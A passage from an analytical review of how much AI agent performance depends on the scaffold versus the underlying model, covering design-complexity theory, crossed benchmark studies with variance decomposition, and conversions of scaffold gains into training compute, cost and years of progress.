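For example, suppose γ = 1, so each new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and every part currently costs 0.1. If the parts are independent, a random attempt to improve one succeeds when its new cost is below 0.1, which happens 10% of the time. If two parts change together, their new costs must add up to less than 0.2, which has a probability of 0.2²/2, or 2%. For d parts with a current combined cost of C, the probability is C^d/d!, as long as C is no more than 1.

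| Parts that change together (d) | Chance of success when each part costs 0.1 | Long-run cost after doubling the attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 50% of before | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 1 in 50 | 71% | 4 times |
| 3 | 1 in 222 | 79% | 8 times |
| 5 | 1 in 3,840 | 87% | 32 times |

The row for three parts is close to the pattern in historical studies of manufacturing, where costs often fall to about 80% of their previous level with each doubling of total production. The match is suggestive, but other combinations of γ and d would give the same figure.

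The power law is also compatible with exponential progress over time if the number of attempts grows exponentially. With γd = 3 and total attempts rising by 20% a year, costs fall by about 6% a year.

In real designs, some parts affect many others and some affect few, so McNerney and colleagues replace d with the design complexity d*. Every part belongs to one or more groups of parts that change together, and it improves mainly through the smallest of these groups. The part whose smallest group is largest determines how fast the whole design improves.

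Suppose changing part A affects only A, changing B affects A and B, and changing C affects all three. C can improve only when all three change together, so d* = 3, and with γ = 1 each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by 21%. If an engineer rearranges the design so that changing C no longer affects A, d* falls to 2 and each doubling cuts the cost by 29%. A better arrangement can therefore speed up later improvement in the parts, even if it doesn't lower the cost when it is introduced.

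The model also produces plateaus in cost followed by sharp drops. In one simulated design of seven parts, four parts tied for slowest to improve, and the total cost fell fairly steadily. In another, a single part improved much more slowly than the rest and came to account for most of the cost, so the total barely moved until a rare successful attempt brought it down sharply. The arrangement of parts stayed the same in both cases, so a sudden step in a performance record doesn't prove that the architecture changed.

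McNerney and colleagues did not test their formula against real design histories. They propose doing so with the dependency charts that engineers already draw, but γ is hard to measure separately, and no one records the number of attempts, so researchers would have to substitute something like total production. The model also assumes that the arrangement stays fixed and that engineers search at random. McNerney and colleagues point out that designs do change and that an intelligent designer should do better than chance. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticizes this family of models for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. The formula is much more useful for explaining why dependence between parts slows progress than for calculating how fast a particular technology will improve.

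### Is a scaffold an architecture?

In an AI agent, the model resembles a component and the scaffold an architecture. Replacing the model while keeping the scaffold looks like improving a component. Reordering the model calls, or adding a step in which the model checks its output, looks like improving the architecture.

The comparison is imperfect because new scaffolds often include new parts. For example, GPT-5.4 nano stayed the same when its scaffold changed from Terminus-2 to Codex, but the agent may have gained tools such as web search, so it would be a mistake to credit the whole improvement to a better arrangement.

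The engine hood is probably a better comparison for changing the model. A scaffold's prompts, limits and error messages may suit the old model for undocumented reasons. If the new model formats its commands differently or stops working on a task sooner, a developer may have to adjust several of these at once. This kind of dependence slows progress in the design-complexity model.

The formula itself is harder to apply, because it needs quantities that add up across parts. Failure rates nearly do when failures are rare and independent. If an agent has a 2% chance of failing at one step and a 3% chance at the next, its overall chance of failure is 4.9%, almost the sum. With chances of 40% and 50%, the overall chance is 70%, well below the sum of 90%. Agents' failures are also often not independent, since a weak model may both choose the wrong file and miss the mistake when it checks its work.

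A more basic problem with the analogy is that a model can change in ways that a disk head cannot. A manufacturer could design a head to fit a particular drive, but the head could not learn to do the work of the other parts. An AI developer can train a model on tasks in a particular scaffold so that it gets better at using that scaffold's tools. Training may also lead to *absorption*, where a later model does by itself what a scaffold did for an earlier one, so that an improvement in the arrangement becomes an improvement in the component.

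Models can also write scaffolds, since a basic one is only a short program. A better model can therefore help design its own scaffold and test many more versions than a human team could. In the design-complexity model, the number of attempts does not depend on the technology, but for AI agents it may rise as the technology improves. Progress would then be faster than the formula predicts from past effort.

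Training a model in a particular scaffold makes it hard to divide the credit between the two, even in a careful experiment. Suppose a developer trains a new model in its own scaffold, and an evaluator then runs both the old and new models in a plain one. The evaluator has held the scaffold fixed, but the new model may score lower than it would in the scaffold it learned to use. Running both models in the developer's scaffold would favor the new model, since the old one was never trained in it.

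## How much of an agent's score comes from its scaffold?

Even if a model was trained for one scaffold, researchers can run it in others to measure how much its score changes. Several teams did this in 2026 and got very different results. In one study, switching scaffolds moved a single model's score by 28 percentage points, while in another, scaffolds accounted for less than 1% of the variation in scores. Both results can be right because the studies compared different models, scaffolds and tasks.

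### Running every model in every scaffold

The cleanest way to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's is a crossed design, in which every model runs in every scaffold on the same tasks. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) used this design to test agents on 107 medical tasks, such as calculating risk scores from patient records and resolving insurance denials in a web browser. It ran five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in each of five scaffolds, including Codex and Claude Code, three times per task, for a total of 8,025 runs.

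A scaffold builds the model's input, carries out its actions and decides when to stop. The tasks, model weights, servers and time limit stay the same when the scaffold changes.

To divide up the variation, they average each repeat's scores over the tasks and write the result as a sum:

y(m, h, s) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m, h) + ε(m, h, s)

Here m is the model, h is the scaffold, s is the repeat, and μ is the mean of all the scores. The model effect α(m) is the model's average score across all scaffolds and repeats, minus μ. The scaffold effect β(h) is the scaffold's average score across all models and repeats, minus μ. The interaction γ(m, h) is the average score for that model and scaffold together, minus the sum μ + α(m) + β(h). The last term, ε, is noise, the difference between one repeat's score and the average for its model and scaffold.

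Squaring each term and adding up the squares over all runs gives four sums. If no combination is missing, they add up exactly to the total variation:

SS(total) = SS(model) + SS(scaffold) + SS(interaction) + SS(noise)

Each sum divided by the total is a share of the variance.

As an example, the six scores that the Center for AI Safety obtained on SWE-bench Pro have a mean of 47.3%. The three models average 42.1% in Terminus-2 and 52.5% in Codex, so the scaffold effects are −5.2 and +5.2 points. The model effects are +5.3 for GPT-5.4, −2.8 for mini and −2.5 for nano. Adding the effects to the mean gives a predicted score of 47.3 + 5.3 + 5.2 = 57.8% for GPT-5.4 in Codex. It scored 54.7%, so the interaction for that pair is −3.1. Squaring each effect and interaction and summing over the six scores attributes 30% of the variance to the model, 59% to the scaffold and 11% to the interaction. With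 only one score per pair, the interaction also includes any noise.

In the medical study, the model mattered much more than the scaffold. Averaged over four groups of tasks, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and noise for 18%. But in the group where agents had to find facts in long patient histories, the scaffold accounted for 25% by itself and 40% with the interaction. In clinical data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, noise accounted for 40%, slightly more than the model's 36%.

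Many of the differences between scaffolds came from agents failing to give any answer. On the calculation and patient-history tasks, Wang and colleagues found that how often an agent gave an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between scaffolds using the same model. On the questions that every scaffold answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. One scaffold, ZeroClaw, reached the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs with one of the models.

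The researchers also built their own scaffold with parts they could switch off. Without the part that summarizes old history, one model's score on browser tasks fell by 39 points, because the history outgrew the input limit in 67 of 72 runs. When the researchers hid the tools behind a search function, the same model found the tools but called them in a way the scaffold rejected. Its token use on the calculation tasks tripled, while its score stayed the same.

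If much of a scaffold's effect comes from avoiding failures like these, scores will differ only slightly among competent scaffolds, and adding one bad scaffold to the comparison will make the effect look large.

### Studies that found large effects

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, published his design and predictions before collecting any data. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants whose questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace compared three scaffolds:

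- ReAct, a standard design in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting in a single loop.
- Planner-actor-rater, in which the same model plays three roles: one plans, one acts, and one judges the answer and can send it back.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without using tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

He ran five models in each scaffold, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error. On the harder of the two levels, the completed runs gave these scores:

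| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5% | 52.9% | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 75.5% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.0% | 84.9% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Starace predicted that, for at least one model on the easier level, the best and worst scaffolds would score at least 10 points apart. Haiku's gap on that level was 23 points. The largest gap he reports is 28 points, for Opus on the harder level.

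The 28-point gap depends on how one treats the lost runs, all of which involved Anthropic's models. Most failed because of an error in how Anthropic's software reported problems fetching web pages. Opus lost 46 of 258 runs in planner-actor-rater but only one in ReAct. Counting the lost runs as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. Starace gets 28 by leaving out the runs with the web-page error. This is reasonable if those runs involved questions of ordinary difficulty, but questions that send an agent to many web pages may well be harder than average.

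ReAct also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds and lacked their text editor, which may partly explain its low scores. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and their scores differ by only 2.5 points for Opus, but by 27.5 for Haiku and 10.8 for Gemini, which lost no runs. The experiment therefore shows large scaffold effects with the tools held constant, though not for Opus, which has the largest headline gap. A statistical test also rejected the hypothesis that scaffolds have the same effect on every model (p < 0.0001).

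A second large result comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton University project that publishes the accuracy and cost of agents. It typically runs a model in a general-purpose scaffold and in one designed for the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues analyzed its results for 18 models to find out whether the model or the scaffold better predicts a score.

They first converted each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. Then they predicted this number from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost. These explained about 52% of the variation, after adjusting for the number of predictors. Adding which scaffold was used improved the prediction more than adding which model was used. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about one hundredth of the cost. Changing scaffolds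 also affected rankings on GAIA, where any two models had only a 58% chance of staying in the same order when both switched.

In the third study, *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct a crossed design from public submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, without running any models. Only 61 of the 134 submissions named a single usable model. Those 61 covered 34 scaffolds and 30 models, but only 55 of the 1,020 possible pairs appeared on the leaderboard.

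For models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 percentage points. For scaffolds that appeared with at least two models, the median gap between the best and worst model was 12.0 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and had the widest range, from 168 to 317 problems solved out of 500, or 29.8 points. Part of that width comes from the number of scaffolds. If scores followed a bell curve, nine scaffolds would span a range about 2.6 times as wide as two would, on average.

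Liu and colleagues also fitted model and scaffold effects to 20 model-scaffold pairs that overlapped enough to be compared. The scaffold effects spanned 37.6 points and the model effects 47.9, though the researchers caution that these ranges are neither causal effects nor shares of variance. The fit's R² of 0.989 is high partly because it estimates 16 numbers from only 20 scores. Random scores would give an R² of about 0.79 on average.

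Selection is a bigger problem, because each team decided which model to use, how much to tune its scaffold for that model and whether to submit the result. Bad combinations that a team tried and dropped are missing, which makes scaffolds look more alike than they are. But a skilled team's extra effort counts as part of its scaffold's effect, which exaggerates the differences between scaffolds. The same scaffold name can also refer to different versions. The company EPAM made three submissions under one scaffold name with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and solved 198, 277 and 314 problems, apparently because the scaffold had changed between submissions.

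The size of these gaps is therefore uncertain, but there is stronger evidence that a scaffold's effect depends on the model. Liu and colleagues tested nine sets of two scaffolds and two models, and in six of them the difference between the scaffolds depended significantly on the model. Sometimes the order reversed. For example, EPAM's scaffold beat Agentless with one model and lost to it with the other.

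### Studies that found small effects

The smallest estimate of the scaffold's effect comes from Exgentic, a study by IBM. According to a blog post about the study, *The Scaffolding Myth* (2026), the choice of scaffold explained 0.6% of the variance in performance, while the choice of model explained 28.2%. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that Bandel and colleagues ran five scaffolds and five models on six benchmarks. They connected the original scaffolds to every benchmark through a common interface, without adapting them to particular tasks.

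Those two figures leave 71% of the variance unexplained, presumably because the total includes differences between tasks or benchmarks. If so, the 0.6% isn't directly comparable with the 12% in the medical study, where Wang and colleagues averaged over tasks before dividing up the variance. The ratio of the model's share to the scaffold's is a fairer comparison, and the studies still disagree on it: it is about 47 to 1 in Exgentic and 5 to 1 in the medical study. Two of Exgentic's five scaffolds were versions of ReAct, which may have made the scaffolds more alike than usual. The agents also had no memory of earlier tasks, so Exgentic couldn't measure gains from scaffolds that improve with experience.

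Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, using more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific fields, from molecular simulation to identifying ions in a solution. They measured each model's reasoning ability with separate questions, then used it to predict success. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that their statistical model explained, the field and breadth of the problem for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

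Ríos-García and colleagues tested only two scaffolds, ReAct and a structured format for calling tools, both of which run the model in a simple loop. The three models differed much more, and included GPT-4o, from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from more than a year later. The researchers conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot fix the agents' reasoning failures, such as ignoring evidence they have collected. That may be true, but a test of two such simple scaffolds is weak evidence for it. Neither scaffold, for example, required the agent to test a hypothesis before accepting it.

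Other studies found small differences in scores alongside large differences elsewhere. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line:

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
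| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

With the same model, the scaffolds' scores differed by 0 to 8 points, and with 50 tasks most of these gaps could easily be due to chance. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

The 40-fold figure may be partly an accounting difference. OpenCode took only slightly more turns than Goose, so the gap comes from the tokens used in each turn. The table and the average number of turns imply about 750 tokens a turn for Goose with Qwen, against about 26,000 for OpenCode. That seems very low for Goose, because a scaffold normally resends the instructions and history with every call. Goose reports only a total, while the counts for the other two scaffolds include text the model had already processed. Vats and Golev consider the ratio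 robust because it uses totals, but they list accounting differences among its possible causes. They counted tokens the same way for OpenHands and OpenCode, and the ratio between those two is only 1.4 for one model and 1.8 for the other.

The scaffolds also failed in different ways, and the pattern was similar for both models. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck. OpenHands more often submitted a plausible but wrong solution, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. These differences would matter to someone supervising the agent even if the scores were identical.

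Zhang, Guan and colleagues used a larger crossed design in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (October 2026), running each of three models in each of three scaffolds. They slowed down seven applications, each made up of many small programs that communicate over a network, and asked agents to make them fast again. The score is the percentage of the lost speed that the agent recovers, or zero if it breaks the application. Each pairing of model and scaffold ran three times on 65 tasks.

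| Average score | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 40.2 | 31.8 | 29.4 |
| OpenHands | 42.0 | 39.2 | 29.8 |
| Claude Code | 38.3 | 39.4 | 23.4 |

On average, the best model beat the worst by 12.7 points, while the best scaffold beat the worst by 3.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. Applying the four-way split to the published scores gives about 64% of the variance to the model, 5% to the scaffold, 12% to the interaction between them and 19% to noise. The gaps between scaffolds were somewhat larger for individual models than on average. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Qwen and the worst for DeepSeek.

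### Why the answers differ

The studies that found small effects mostly compared scaffolds that give a model similar abilities. Both coding studies included OpenCode and OpenHands, which are general-purpose scaffolds for editing files and running commands. Vats and Golev made their scaffolds even more alike by giving all three nearly the same instructions and the same four-part guide to solving problems. This made the experiment well controlled, but prompts are part of a scaffold, so it also removed some of what the experiment was supposed to measure.

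About half of the failed attempts had produced working code that was no faster, often because the agent had fixed the wrong part. Zhang, Guan and colleagues therefore gave Qwen in Claude Code a tool that the standard scaffolds lacked, which measures where an application spends its time. The score rose 8.3 points, from 39.4 to 47.7. This was a single run, but the gain is larger than the gap between any two of the standard scaffolds for any of the models. A small difference among existing scaffolds doesn't mean that a new kind of scaffold would add little.

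The studies also differ in whether the scaffolds were designed for the tasks. Most comparisons in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard are between a specialist scaffold and one particular generalist, whereas Exgentic allowed no tailoring. The leaderboard results are therefore better evidence of how much a developer can gain by building for a known task, and Exgentic's results are more useful for choosing among ready-made scaffolds for an unfamiliar one. Gundlach and colleagues warn that specialist scaffolds may fit their benchmarks too closely to work as well elsewhere.

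Specialist scaffolds also complicate the statistics. Most of them run on only one benchmark, so a high score could mean that the scaffold is good or that the benchmark is easy. Gundlach and colleagues account for the benchmark before they add the scaffold, which removes the difference in difficulty. But they still can't tell whether a specialist is better in general or only on the benchmark it runs on. On some benchmarks, the comparison also relies on very few models. The leaderboard's data for USACO, a competitive programming benchmark, include 13 models but only 14 pairs of model and scaffold, so just one model ran in both scaffolds.

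Whether a study holds cost constant may matter even more. Stronger models usually cost more, so when Gundlach and colleagues control for price, they also remove part of the difference between models. They found that scaffolds explain more of the variation in accuracy than models do at a given price, which doesn't imply that scaffolds explain more of it overall.

Another analysis of the same leaderboard supports this reading. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 29,923 individual runs without adjusting for cost. They put the probability that models vary more than scaffolds at about 50%. The two analyses also differ in other ways, including the number of models, so cost may not be the whole explanation.

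Hardy and colleagues also found an 84% probability that scaffolds differ more than models do in *which* tasks they help to solve. Two scaffolds can therefore have the same total score while being good at quite different tasks, and anyone who compares only totals will conclude that the choice between them hardly matters.

Small samples also make scaffold effects hard to measure. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test of three models in four scaffolds on customer-service tasks. Scores for the same model differed by up to 26.7 points between scaffolds, nearly as much as in the GAIA experiment. But each combination of model and scaffold attempted only 15 tasks, so 26.7 points is a difference of four tasks, and none of the gaps for individual models was statistically significant. ReAct scored lowest with all three models, which is better evidence of a scaffold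 effect than the size of any one gap.

More tasks would help in a case like that, but they wouldn't make up for having few scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues estimated how reliably each benchmark in the leaderboard ranks models when the ranking is meant to hold for scaffolds in general. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimates ran from 0.15 to 0.84. Because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. For ranking specific pairs of model and scaffold, the reliability of the same data is 0.94 or higher.

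### Why the scaffold has no fixed share

The scaffold's share of the variance in scores depends on how different the models in the sample are, as well as on the scaffolds, so it can't serve as a single measure of how much the scaffold matters. The following table compares this share with the largest difference in score that changing the scaffold made for any one model. The shares come from applying the same formula to each study's published scores.

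| Study | Models × scaffolds | Largest gap for one model | Scaffold's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, SWE-bench Pro | 3 × 2 | 14.7 points | 59% |
| Vats and Golev, Terminal-Bench Pro | 2 × 3 | 8 points | 34% |
| Starace, GAIA (harder level) | 5 × 3 | 29 points | 14% |
| Zhang, Guan and colleagues, slowed-down applications | 3 × 3 | 7.6 points | 5% |

Starace found by far the largest gap, but the scaffold's share in his data is less than half its share in the Terminal-Bench Pro study. His models ranged from Haiku to GPT-5.5, and the differences between them make up most of the total. Vats and Golev tested two models that performed similarly, so even a small scaffold effect takes up a large share. With only 50 tasks, much of that 34% share may be noise.

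The share can change just as much within a single experiment. These are the results for the harder GAIA questions, calculated from the same completed runs after leaving out one model or one scaffold:

| Included | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models and three scaffolds | 72% | 14% | 14% |
| Without Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 56% | 24% |
| Without ReAct | 86% | 1% | 13% |

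Haiku is much weaker than the other four models, which are fairly similar to one another, so the scaffold seems to matter most when Haiku is excluded. When ReAct is excluded instead, the two remaining scaffolds have almost the same average, and the scaffold's share falls to about the level that Exgentic reported. But those two scaffolds still differ by 27.5 points for Haiku and by 10.8 points in the opposite direction for Gemini. These differences nearly cancel in the averages and count as interaction between model and scaffold. A scaffold with a 1% share can therefore still have a large effect on particular models.

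Wang and colleagues ran into the same problem in the medical study. They compared how much scores vary when only the scaffold changes with how much they vary when only the model changes. For N runs, the two average variances are:

changing the scaffold: [SS(scaffold) + SS(interaction)] / N

changing the model: [SS(model) + SS(interaction)] / N

For the patient-history tasks, the first was 0.64 times the second with all five models, but 1.45 times the second with only the three models in the paper's main table. So whether the model or the scaffold mattered more depended on which models the researchers included.

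A gap in points is easier to interpret, as long as it is reported with the names of the model, the two scaffolds and the benchmark. The gap may still differ for another model.

None of these shares can easily explain progress over time, because they describe differences between scaffolds at one time. Suppose every scaffold developer adopts the same improvement during a year, and it raises every agent's score by 10 points. Scaffolds produced the entire gain, but the scaffold's share stays the same because scaffold effects are measured as differences from the average.

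## Can a scaffold's gain be expressed as training compute, money or time?

Gains in points are hard to compare across benchmarks because ten points may be much harder to get on one than on another. Researchers have therefore tried to convert gains into units that also apply to progress in models, such as training compute, money saved or years of ordinary progress.

### From points to training compute

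Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the *compute-equivalent gain*. This is the factor by which training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training a model) would have to grow to match the improvement from a scaffold or tool. The estimate has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
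2. Measure its score with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the enhancement would reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step is the hardest because it requires knowing how the score rises with training compute. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running experiments, and those results often gave only a lower bound. For example, GPT-3.5 in LATS, a scaffold that searches through a tree of possible actions, beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt on a set of programming problems. They estimated that GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train, so LATS was worth more than a tenfold increase in training compute.

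In other cases they drew a line through the scores of two models. On one set of math problems, about 200 times as much training compute raised the score by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. A better way of training the verifier, a model that picks the best of many candidate answers, added 8 points. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, getting those 8 points from training compute alone would take 200^(8/20), or about 8 times as much.

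The survey sorts enhancements into five kinds. Here is one example of each:

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, trained to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, math and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought, which prompts the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
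| Scaffolding | LATS | Over 10 on programming problems | None | 80 times |
| Solution choice | A verifier that rates 100 candidate answers | Over 26 on math word problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |

"Scaffolding" in this table covers only part of what "scaffold" normally means. The data enhancements, however, change the model's weights, so they are improvements to the model.

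Most of the gains in the survey were equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute, and several to more than 20 times, while the one-time costs were typically below 1% of the original training compute. But a scaffold also adds to the cost of every task, whereas a developer pays for training only once. Suppose a model cost $5 million to train, and a scaffold improves it as much as ten times the training compute would, but raises the cost of a task from one cent to 80 cents. Training with ten times the compute would cost another $45 million, so the scaffold is cheaper for up to about 57 million tasks, or somewhat more if the larger model also costs more to run.

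These estimates are now mostly of historical interest because they describe older models such as GPT-3 and PaLM. Some were also too high when they appeared. The chain-of-thought figure relied on the largest version of PaLM, which Google had trained on too little text for its size. That made extra compute look less useful than it was, so the prompt looked more valuable. Lifland, Becker and Campos cite later data from better-trained models in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, which put the gain at about 1.5 on several tasks.

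### Flat curves and impossible tasks

If a scaffold adds g points and each tenfold increase in training compute adds b points, then:

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(g/b)

The slope b is in the exponent, so it matters enormously. The same 10-point gain can be worth almost anything:

| Points added by ten times the compute | Compute-equivalent gain of a 10-point improvement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 100 |
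| 2.5 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 10 billion |

A multiplier of 10,000 may therefore mean only that more training hardly helps on this benchmark. Small errors in the slope b also cause large errors in the multiplier. If b is between 2 and 3 points, the 10-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by between about 2,200 and 100,000.

Google trained PaLM further on carefully cleaned scientific papers. In their survey, Davidson and colleagues estimated that this helped as much as multiplying the original training compute by 5 on a set of easier math problems and by 1,700 on a harder set. Adding a majority vote among several answers raised the second figure to 1.2 million. They considered some of these numbers implausibly high and suspected that the straight-line assumption had failed.

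When b is zero, the multiplier is infinite. Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many agents, including one that ran chemistry experiments through laboratory equipment, because a model without a scaffold can't do such tasks at all. More training also doesn't give a model an internet connection, and Lifland and colleagues doubt that a future GPT-6 without internet access could beat GPT-4 with access at tasks that require acting online.

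The effect of a scaffold is less obvious when it supplies no new information or equipment and only organizes the model's work. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested whether a model could learn to do without such a scaffold. They recorded a model working in a scaffold and then trained a second model of the same size to reproduce the whole record in one pass.

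In the largest test, the scaffold called a model with 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) up to 85 times on each competition math problem. Some calls proposed solutions and others combined them. The model solved about 31% of problems alone and 43.6% in the scaffold. A model of the same size trained on the records leveled off near 36%. Adjusting more of its weights during training barely helped, but switching to a model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap with the scaffold's score.

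Gai and colleagues also prove a version of this result for finding a route through a network of one-way links. The scaffold keeps a list of the points it has reached and uses the model only for the trivial task of checking whether a link runs from one point to another. With N points, it needs at most N² checks. A model of fixed depth can't solve every such problem by itself if its written reasoning grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, assuming a widely believed but unproven conjecture in complexity theory.

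So whether the multiplier is finite can depend on what the extra compute is used for. In these experiments, training the same-size model more didn't close the gap, however much data the researchers used. A model with 2.4 times as many parameters closed it on the math problems, and longer reasoning closed it on a separate arithmetic task. The training experiments only tested imitation of the scaffold's records, so another training method might do better on the math problems. But the proof's limit on fixed-depth models with short reasoning applies to any training method.

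### What the same score costs

Instead of asking how much training would match a scaffold, one can ask how much cheaper the scaffold makes a given score. This works even for tasks that no model can do alone, because the comparison is between two scaffolds. In their study of scaffolds, Gundlach and colleagues converted the most extreme saving they found, about 100-fold at the same accuracy, into time:

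years of progress = log(price ratio) ÷ log(yearly fall in price)

If prices for a fixed level of performance fall tenfold a year, a 100-fold saving is worth log(100)/log(10), or two years.

The tenfold rate comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which tracked the cost of running benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Cheaper hardware and stronger competition accounted for part of the fall, and the paper attributes a factor of about 3 to better algorithms. The estimates varied widely with the score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, prices fell much faster for high scores than for low ones.

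| Yearly fall in price | What it measures | Years equivalent to a 100-fold saving |
|---|---|---|
| 31 times | Highest-scoring group on GPQA Diamond | 1.3 |
| 10 times | Rate used in the scaffold study | 2.0 |
| 5.3 times | GPQA Diamond overall | 2.8 |
| 3 times | Algorithms alone | 4.2 |
| 1.7 times | Lowest-scoring group on GPQA Diamond | 8.7 |

The scaffold study calls the tenfold fall "algorithmic progress", but the threefold rate fits that description better. At the threefold rate, the best scaffold switch would be worth about four years instead of two. That rate is uncertain, too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 3.22 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75. Over that interval, a 100-fold saving is worth between 2.4 and 10.7 years.

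Of these price trends, the one for SWE-bench Verified is the most relevant to software agents and the least certain. The central estimate is that prices fall by a factor of 4.7 a year, but the 90% interval runs from 0.68 to 32, so the data are also compatible with rising prices (a factor below 1).

The 100-fold saving is also exceptional. The clearest example comes from CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the differences between scaffolds were irregular, and on GAIA, switching to the specialist scaffold made some models less accurate, more expensive or both. Some specialist scaffolds raised accuracy only by using many more tokens. At the tenfold rate, a scaffold that halved the price would be worth less than four months.

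Calling any saving "two years of progress" also assumes that progress means getting the same results for less. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, points out that the cost of a given score is finite only if the agent can reach it. The saving would fully describe a new model's advantage if each new model lowered the cost of every score by the same factor, but METR sees some reason to believe that new models also reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price. A scaffold that makes today's model 100 times cheaper therefore may not let it do what a model released two years later will do.

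The budget affects the comparison too. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limit on what agents may spend changes both their measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. If a scaffold looks much better at one dollar per task, its advantage may grow or disappear at a hundred dollars.

### Pricing the gain in human work

Another way to value an agent's work is to compare it with what people could do for the same money. In a companion post, METR (2026) defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and human experts achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the experts on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

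METR tried expressing gains in money and time on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two regular contributors suggested that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. After spending more than $10,000 on agents, METR estimated horizons of $0 to $3,000. The upper figure equals 20 hours of human work at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour.

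METR thinks its scaffold was inefficient. It gave the agents constant access to expensive hardware, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. But METR expects that a more efficient scaffold would barely change the horizon and would probably not raise the largest improvement the agents reached.

For example, suppose an agent gets stuck after a 1.2% improvement. Humans would need to spend about $3,000 to match it, so the expenditure horizon is $3,000 if the agent spends less than that. If a better scaffold then cuts the agent's cost from $2,000 to $200, the horizon stays at $3,000, while the price measure shows a tenfold gain. Both measures are right, because the scaffold made the agent cheaper without helping it get further.

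### SaferAI's forecast

These methods estimate the value of existing enhancements. The organization SaferAI also wanted to know how much more capable a model might become after its release, as people develop new enhancements for it. This matters most for models that are openly available or stolen, because the developer can't take them back. For SaferAI, Lifland and colleagues extended the 2023 survey into a trend and estimated that compute-equivalent gain grows about tenfold a year. They published the work in 2024 as preparation for experiments and warned readers not to take this number too seriously.

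They first adjusted each estimate to an imaginary average task. For example, they credited WebGPT, a model trained to use a web browser, with a gain of 20 on answering questions. They guessed that this skill covered two fifths of what they cared about, which reduced the gain to 8.

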